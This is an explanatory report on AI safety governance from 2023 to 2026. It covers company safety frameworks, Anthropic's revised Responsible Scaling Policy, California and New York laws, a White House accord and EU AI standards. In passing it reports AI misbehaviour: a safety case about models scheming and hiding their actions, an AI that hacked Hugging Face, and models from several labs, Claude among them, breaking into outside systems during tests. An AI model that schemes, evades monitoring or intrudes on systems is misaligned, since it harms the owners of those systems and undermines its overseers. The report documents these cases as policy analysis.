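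xAI's framework contained numbers, which many companies avoid, but one threshold was oddly lenient. To guard against losing control of a model, xAI said it would deploy a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, called the framework dreadful and argued that the test had little to do with the danger of losing control.

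xAI therefore supplied the missing document without fixing much of the substance. Even the document may owe less to critics than it seems. At the end of July xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code, which requires a framework of this kind, and the finished version appeared three weeks later. The critics had been complaining since May.

Outsiders could easily prove that Google and xAI were late, because anyone can check a date. Arguing about the quality of a framework takes expertise and rarely makes headlines. A company that wants to end the bad publicity can therefore publish something quickly and expect most of the attention to fade.

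### When openness attracts criticism

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had an unusually detailed safety case, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one addressed scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it could both hide its actions as well as a top human could and understand its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

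Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the safety case using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on the model's release or had written it purely as research. Google had not defined "severe harm" in it, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on the tasks Google had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack those abilities in real use.

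They also attacked the assumption that only a very stealthy model could do severe damage. Their first example was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 even though nobody had hidden anything. Their second example, an error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below the billion-dollar loss they had set as the threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure is enough to support their point.

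In a closing statement, the reviewers warned that publishing criticism of a safety case could discourage developers from sharing such cases in future. To reduce that risk, they tried to keep their critique constructive and grounded in evidence. Before they began, they asked Google DeepMind what its main claim meant, and they let the company comment on a draft. They praised its decision to publish and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also accepted that a company may need to keep some evidence secret, as long as it says the evidence exists and shows it to trusted reviewers where possible.

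These precautions are sensible and did not require the team to soften its findings, but they can't remove the basic unfairness. Google DeepMind received a long list of faults because it had written a long argument, while a company that publishes no safety case gives reviewers nothing to examine. Scorecards partly correct this, because a company scores zero where it has published nothing.

### Whether criticism has made companies quieter

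No well-documented case shows an AI developer cutting back its safety disclosures because critics had used them against it, but a company would have little reason to admit doing so. Developers' average score on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard produced mainly by Stanford researchers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and companies. Developers were especially secretive about their training data. Disclosing that data can lead to copyright lawsuits, and fear of being sued may well have discouraged openness more than fear of criticism did.

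Facebook's handling of CrowdTangle is a clearer warning. CrowdTangle, which Facebook owned, let journalists see which posts were spreading fastest. Reporters used it to show that right-wing commentators often topped the list, which embarrassed the company. The New York Times reported in 2021 that executives had argued over the tool and that Facebook had broken up the team behind it. The company closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and offered a replacement that fewer journalists could use.

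Other evidence from AI points the opposite way. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. That evidently did not put Anthropic off, since METR published a review of a newer report in March 2026. Google also released Gemini 3 Pro more openly after months of complaints about its predecessor. Both companies had reasons to continue, including customers who want evidence of safety, whereas journalists gave Facebook no such reason to keep CrowdTangle.

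Whether criticism discourages disclosure probably depends on how critics use the information. A reviewer who finds a weak argument gives the developer something to fix, but headlines that treat every disclosed fault as a scandal make developers less willing to disclose the next one. A legal duty to publish would reduce the problem, since a company could no longer escape criticism by saying nothing.

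### From pledge to state law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and more outside checking of companies' claims. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study that scored the White House pledges, helped write the report. State senator Scott Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of the group's advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

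Since January 2026 the law has made several of the voluntary promises compulsory. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, so Google could no longer wait three weeks after a release. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

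Complaints about uneven promises clearly influenced this law, and the critics who made them can fairly claim some credit for it. The legislature noted in the act's opening findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

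The pledges also limited what the law required. California mostly required what the leading companies had already agreed to do, and each company still writes its own framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The outcome is consistent with both Wildeford's hope that voluntary practice prepares the way for law and the experiments in which a modest voluntary programme reduced support for stricter rules.

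New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress blocks state AI laws first.

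The California law already lets critics do more than embarrass companies. In February 2026 Fortune reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the project had misread the framework. A year earlier, the same dispute would have been about a broken promise, with no possibility of a fine. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI over its AI hacking the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs sued under a California computer crime law and cited the new transparency act to argue that the AI's autonomy was no defence.

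### The accord of September 2026

The federal government returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

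1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

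This is roughly how large companies already oversee their accounts, which may explain why six rivals agreed on it so quickly. A source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the idea at a White House state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he then drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed Biden's pledges, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord.

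Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which is best placed to punish a company for a false promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

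Critics repeated the complaint of 2023. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), which called the accord a positive step in many ways, said it left questions unanswered.

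On 3 December the White House published deadlines that were missing from the original text. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

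### What the complaints achieved

Accidents explain the accord's timing better than criticism does. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and the clause about unintended access is plainly a response to those disclosures. The companies also had reason to show they could govern themselves while Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed new rules.

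The complaints may have influenced the new accord's content more. The 2023 pledges named nobody to check the companies, and researchers and journalists had been pointing this out for three years. The new accord provides for an auditor and a board committee, and its December deadlines let outsiders see whether a company is late. Nobody involved has publicly credited the critics, but the similarity between their complaints and the new terms is suggestive, because the accidents alone could have led to a promise of better security without an auditor.

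The accord does much less to meet the other main request, that the public be able to verify the results. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers commits a company to publishing the auditors' findings. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which the Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse is meant to prevent. The audits could check procedures rather than results, as Responsible Care's did. In January anyone will be able to check whether the six AI companies have hired auditors, but how much the public learns about the findings will depend on what the companies decide to release or what California and New York require them to release.

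## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and that California now requires, follow a pattern Anthropic set in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy went further than its White House pledges of two months earlier, because the company promised to stop developing or releasing models it could not make safe enough. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. By the autumn, some of Anthropic's harshest critics were people who share its stated fears about AI.

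### How the policy worked

The core of the policy was a set of rules of the form "if a model can do this, these protections must be in place". Anthropic grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models.

Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic worried that a model could give real help with such a weapon to someone with only basic technical training, and it tested its new models for this ability. If it could not rule the ability out, it had to have the ASL-3 protections working before release. These included classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), limits on access, and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back and stop work on more capable ones until they were.

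In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer make a strong enough case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, was below the threshold. It had been preparing the ASL-3 protections, so it switched them on and released the model without a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy and later joined Anthropic, believes that without the policy the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common deadline.

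The promise to pause had an exception, which Anthropic put in a footnote. In the 2023 version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent catastrophe. The second version's exception was much wider. Anthropic might lower its own protections if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It said it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle, but few people outside the company seem to have read them that way.

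### The dispute of 2023

Karnofsky developed the idea with METR. They hoped a company would work hard on a protection if missing its own published standard would embarrass it. They also wanted to give legislators something already tried, and to build agreement about which abilities were dangerous. Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about the likelihood of a catastrophe might still agree that a company should stop under certain conditions. Such agreement could lead to a law. He has since said that a voluntary pause by one company was never a central aim.

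Critics replied that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. They thought a pause would depend on whether Anthropic's leaders still considered it a good idea when the time came, and the policy didn't state that condition.

Some also objected that the approach drew people away from advocacy. They wanted AI safety advocates to tell governments that progress was already too fast and to ask for limits on the computing power used in training, but many of the field's best people went to work on thresholds and tests instead. One critic later estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into such plans, though others in the field thought this estimate was too high.

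Events have supported both sides to some extent. California, New York and the EU all built on company frameworks when they wrote their rules, so those frameworks did provide a route to regulation. But the American laws let each company decide what would make it stop, so the promise to pause that had made Anthropic's policy unusual did not become a general legal duty. Anthropic then rewrote that promise, as the critics had predicted.

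### What changed in version 3

Anthropic released version 3 on 24 February 2026. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release if risks would exceed acceptable levels | No such promise |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required, with the exception for competitors | Required whatever competitors do |
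| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, with a written case recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future protections | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals, none of them binding |
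| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised to try to match any competitor whose protections were more effective, if the cost was comparable. But it changed the starting point for future models. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could weaken if competitors were lax. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

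The Risk Reports help outsiders because they can cover models that Anthropic uses internally and has never released. The company also has to explain why it decided to proceed. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since questioned the method behind one of these assessments while agreeing that the risk was low. But Anthropic usually judges its own work. An outside review is required only when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant part of the report before publication.

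Anthropic also deleted the policy's references to hacking without giving a reason. Two months later it restricted access to Mythos because the model was so good at hacking. A critic could fairly cite this as a reason not to rely on any company's list of dangers, including the longer list in the policy's earlier versions.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had argued for the change for about a year. His main reason was that Anthropic could not meet the next set of requirements, which implied protecting model weights against state-backed hackers at the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without a pause that could last for years, or restrictions that would amount to one.

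Karnofsky thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably achieve little. The company had switched on the ASL-3 protections because it couldn't show that the risk from weapons was low. Nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He argued that if Anthropic had stopped all development on such evidence, many people would have accused it of raising a false alarm while its competitors carried on.

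The old rules also affected Anthropic's judgement. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may shut down the business, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. The rules could also misdirect effort. Karnofsky worried that work on a few prominent security measures had drawn attention away from the many small weaknesses that any company needs to fix.

Karnofsky's critics were angriest about what Anthropic had let people believe. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Others said people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

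They also argued that removing the consequence of crossing the thresholds changed the nature of the policy, whereas everybody had expected Anthropic to adjust the thresholds themselves as it learned more. Some mentioned money too, since Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when the company sold shares and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Another response to Karnofsky is that, if his reasoning is right, a company that gives up a protection it considers necessary because of competition should tell the public so loudly and campaign for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point. Soares, writing as So8res, argued later in the year that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that supposedly make it necessary.

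Karnofsky's argument about incentives is his strongest, but it counts against another of his arguments. If everyone inside the company had regarded the promise as easy to revise, it would not have distorted anybody's judgement. The old rule must therefore have had some force, which Anthropic gave up along with the distortion. Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3 and ended with a fairly positive one, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits a high risk in a report and defends the release anyway, it will attract much less attention than it would have by breaking a promise.

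### Criticism, competition or missing laws

Criticism doesn't explain well why Anthropic removed the pause. Most people who attacked the policy wanted a firmer promise. Others thought its whole emphasis was wrong, including Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She said in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. In her view, it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". None of this criticism called for version 3. If anything, the certainty of a bad reception may have delayed it, since Karnofsky complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable.

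Competition is a much better explanation, and it is the main reason Anthropic gave. The company argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that also profits from staying ahead. However, Anthropic had written the same reasoning into its exception years earlier, so it didn't invent the argument in 2026.

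The lack of regulation matters because a law binding every developer would have removed much of this problem, at least within one country. Karnofsky agreed that sufficient regulation looked unlikely, but said he had known that for some time and mainly wanted to correct design flaws. One of the policy's early defenders instead said that the original plan had depended on turning such policies into law, and that a plan based on transparency made more sense now that this had become very unlikely.

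California's SB 53 may also have influenced version 3, because it makes ambitious promises legally risky. Anthropic did not give the law as a reason for the new version, and it wrote a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, which would have reduced the risk. Still, legislators who make voluntary promises enforceable should expect companies to write more cautious ones.

Anthropic probably dropped the promise because competition made it unwilling to pause alone and its models were approaching the point where it might have had to. Better laws could have changed the competitive situation. The public criticism Anthropic faced before 2026 evidently wasn't enough to deter it from dropping the promise.

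### A leaked bill and nine complaints

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that progress had to slow so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer.

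His company's proposal for a federal law disappointed many of the people who had welcomed this. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was, because the government would have to persuade a court first. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

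Anthropic answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. Cimino listed four criticisms and promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He said it was probably time to reconsider how great a potential harm must be before the rules apply. But he defended the role of the courts and offered only to keep discussing it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the planned revision.

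This is the clearest example of critics influencing Anthropic that year. Cimino, the person responsible, gave the criticism as his reason for promising a change that addressed part of it. The success was small, because the change was to a draft that Congress had not taken up, and Mowshowitz thought Cimino had missed the central objection, that Anthropic should not have offered Congress such a weak starting point.

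Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate known for investigating AI companies, then asked what sort of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz summarises his nine complaints, four of which concerned the race: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the growing share of that research led by its model Claude. Two concerned version 3 and the separate compliance framework, which had no binding rules on models used inside the company. The rest were the draft bill, a remark that "you can’t do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In the letter, Anthropic had blamed a faulty test set-up and played down the model's own behaviour. It later withdrew part of the letter.

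In a long reply, Amodei called the criticism constructive and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get "harshly criticized basically every day". He agreed that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He said the policy changes gave Anthropic necessary flexibility, and that the first four items were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He also listed costly steps the company had taken for safety that year, such as supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

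Mowshowitz praised the reply and accepted that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot by taking these actions, though he thought it had little choice in several cases. Amodei mainly conceded points that were easy to concede. He admitted errors in what the company had told Congress and the public, but did not change his position on the pause or on spending. A welcoming tone is a good sign in an institution under attack, but it can also make it easier for the institution to accept criticism without acting on it.

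### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety launched a much less friendly statement on 18 November, just before the share sale. Early signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields Medal winners in mathematics, and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. The heads of ControlAI, PauseAI and The Midas Project also signed. Some signatories had other reasons to dislike Anthropic or were competing with it, such as the chief executive of the Authors Guild and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 five days later.

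According to Constantin, the organisers said that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it had dropped its commitment to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge about the pause is accurate, except that *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". The company announced version 3 of the policy publicly, and Karnofsky published a long defence of it the same day. "Quietly" fits the earlier widening of the exception in a footnote much better. On lobbying, the leaked draft supports the organisers, but Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

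The statement made no demand that Anthropic could meet, so nobody can judge whether the company complied. Its signatories asked people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, without saying whether that meant refusing to buy its shares, work for it or believe it. A more specific demand would have lost some signatories, since a campaigner for a pause and a founder who wants faster progress could not have agreed on one.

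Some groups were reportedly afraid to sign, which would be understandable. Anthropic's founders and employees have become a likely source of money for AI safety work, and the company has given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Evaluators need its permission to examine its unreleased models. A researcher who hopes to work there, or whose friends do, may also prefer not to sign. If many critics censor themselves like this, public criticism of Anthropic will come mostly from people who need nothing from the company and often know less about what happens inside it.

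It is hard to tell how common this is, because nobody publishes the criticism that would help most in judging the problem. METR's leaders are not among the early signatories, but METR tries to stay neutral and may simply have disagreed with the text. The leaders of many safety groups did sign.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic therefore moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to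 protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and recommended a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

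It is unclear whether the critics caused the delay. Amodei had called for slower progress in September, before the leaked bill, Calvin's complaints or the statement. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may well have decided before the 18th to wait. Amodei did not credit any critic. The signatories hadn't asked for a delay, and nobody outside the company knows what it would have done without them. Years of pressure from its own employees and from people like Calvin may have made its leaders more willing to wait, but that is only a reasonable guess.

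People also dispute how much the delay achieved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that developers' choices can change the size of AI's risks, and he considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

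Anthropic may lose six weeks to its competitors on one model, but the delay has a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities because the company's other research continues. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait, the less noticed of the two measures, matters more. Lifland welcomed both measures but still wanted a pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

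The delay resembles what the old policy was supposed to produce. Anthropic found that its protections fell short of what the next model required and waited. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding promise. Under the earlier policy, though, outsiders could have checked the decision against a published standard. Anthropic instead set the standard itself and told the public after the delay had begun.

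### Criticising the company most likely to listen

Anthropic's defenders complain that it attracts so much criticism because it has published so much, as Google DeepMind did with its safety case. Critics could compare successive versions of Anthropic's policy line by line and find a change in a footnote. One critic later regretted this imbalance in a personal blog post, *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, which credits Anthropic with a better safety culture than OpenAI and with sacrifices that suggest it cares. Karnofsky worried that if people treat every weakened promise as a disgrace, companies will be afraid to admit that a promise was a mistake.

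The reply is that a misleading promise does its own harm, even if other companies behave worse. Someone may take a job at Anthropic, or decide that a law is less urgent, because the company seems to have bound itself to stop. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, a modest voluntary programme reduced support for stricter rules. *The MisAnthropic Statement* gave a similar reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that its rivals were in the same race but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A company that gains staff, customers and political influence from a reputation for safety can't reasonably expect people to judge it only against competitors that claim less.

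Critics also have a practical reason to press Anthropic hardest. Its chief executive answers critics in detail, and its lobbyists promised to edit a bill after a weekend of complaints. Many of its employees joined because of its mission and can repeat an outsider's argument in a meeting. Karnofsky also expected the policy to work through embarrassment, so if critics had spared Anthropic for being the most responsible developer, they would have removed much of the pressure meant to keep it responsible.

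Other companies could draw two dangerous lessons from Anthropic's experience. A rival that watched Anthropic in 2026 might conclude that detailed promises only give its enemies material. It might also conclude from version 3 that a company can drop its most important promise and still hold a record share sale nine months later. Williams and Freund fear this second effect, in which other companies cite Anthropic's retreat to excuse their own but don't add the new reports. If critics held back, companies would be less likely to draw the first lesson but more likely to draw the second.

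The new laws make it harder for companies to avoid making commitments, but a nervous company can still write a vague framework. Critics can discourage vagueness by asking every developer the same questions, as in the scorecards, and by judging a company less harshly for a retreat it explains openly than for one it hides. Amodei could answer Calvin's list item by item, which he could not do with a general call to reject the company.

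## Europe's AI standards and code of practice

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause partly because no law required the company to keep it. The European Union has had a law on AI, the AI Act, since August 2024. The act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which describe how makers of high-risk AI systems can meet their duties, and to a code of practice, which does the same for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Critics attacked both while experts were still writing them. The code came out two months late, but the rules it supports took effect on time. The standards fell more than a year behind, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that depend on them.

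### How a standard gains legal force

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, as systems that sort job applications or assess loans could. Its maker has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and let humans oversee the system. The act states these duties broadly. For instance, it requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" without saying how much risk that is.

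Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests them from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. Its experts write a draft, the national bodies collect public comments on it in a stage called the enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows.

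The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A company can also prove compliance in its own way, but that is riskier and probably more expensive. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. The wording of the standard matters even more because companies assess the compliance of most high-risk systems themselves.

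### Three years to the first standard

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. That would have given companies 15 months to apply them before the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final text of the act, and the committee's target moved to 2026.

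One dispute delayed the work by more than a year. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its systems within the rules. Other experts objected that this standard covered organisations, whereas the AI Act covers products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, which could have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. The Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable, and the committee wrote a new one.

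The new standard, EN 18286, was due to open for public comment on 10 September 2025 but opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It was the first standard to give companies legal protection under the AI Act.

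CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard at the end of July, when those on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping were still to come. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was a draft, with a Slovenian edition dated July 2026. A company can therefore now show that it has the right procedures, but has much less help proving that its system is secure or that its risks are acceptable.

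### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore made its own list. It found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who said they belonged to the committee, then adding people whom others had named and a few from sources such as conference pages. Of the 143, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

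The European Commission cited a different count in its reply to a complaint from the campaigners. It referred to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness, led by a trade union representative, had sent out the questionnaire.

Neither count is very reliable. The campaigners' list leaves out anyone who doesn't mention the committee online, and the Commission puts the number of experts at over 200. The other count relies on a questionnaire, which people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. The two counts may describe much the same committee, since a self-employed consultant could be counted as "independent" in one and as part of industry in the other.

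Member counts are also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the text. Large companies can join the national bodies of every country where they have an office. One expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), by contrast, receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the time and complexity of the process kept many civil society groups out.

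There is evidence on the other side too. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The large companies held up the work for a year, but they lost the argument over the international standard. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that such delays were deliberate, because global companies prefer international standards. They offered no proof, and a committee that works by consensus can be slow without anyone trying to obstruct it.

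The campaigners wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. In July 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission answered that drafts aren't law until it lists them, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. It also refused to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair reason to let those companies' experts take part, but a weak reason not to publish who employs them.

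In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviewed standards properly before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. Her suggestions came sixteen months after the complaint and six weeks after the first standard gained legal force, so they can affect only later standards.

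### Speeding up

The opposite complaint was that JTC 21 was too slow. Companies faced a legal deadline without the documents meant to help them meet it, and small firms could least afford lawyers to work out what the act required. More openness could add to the delay, since every new participant has to learn the procedures and can submit comments that somebody must answer.

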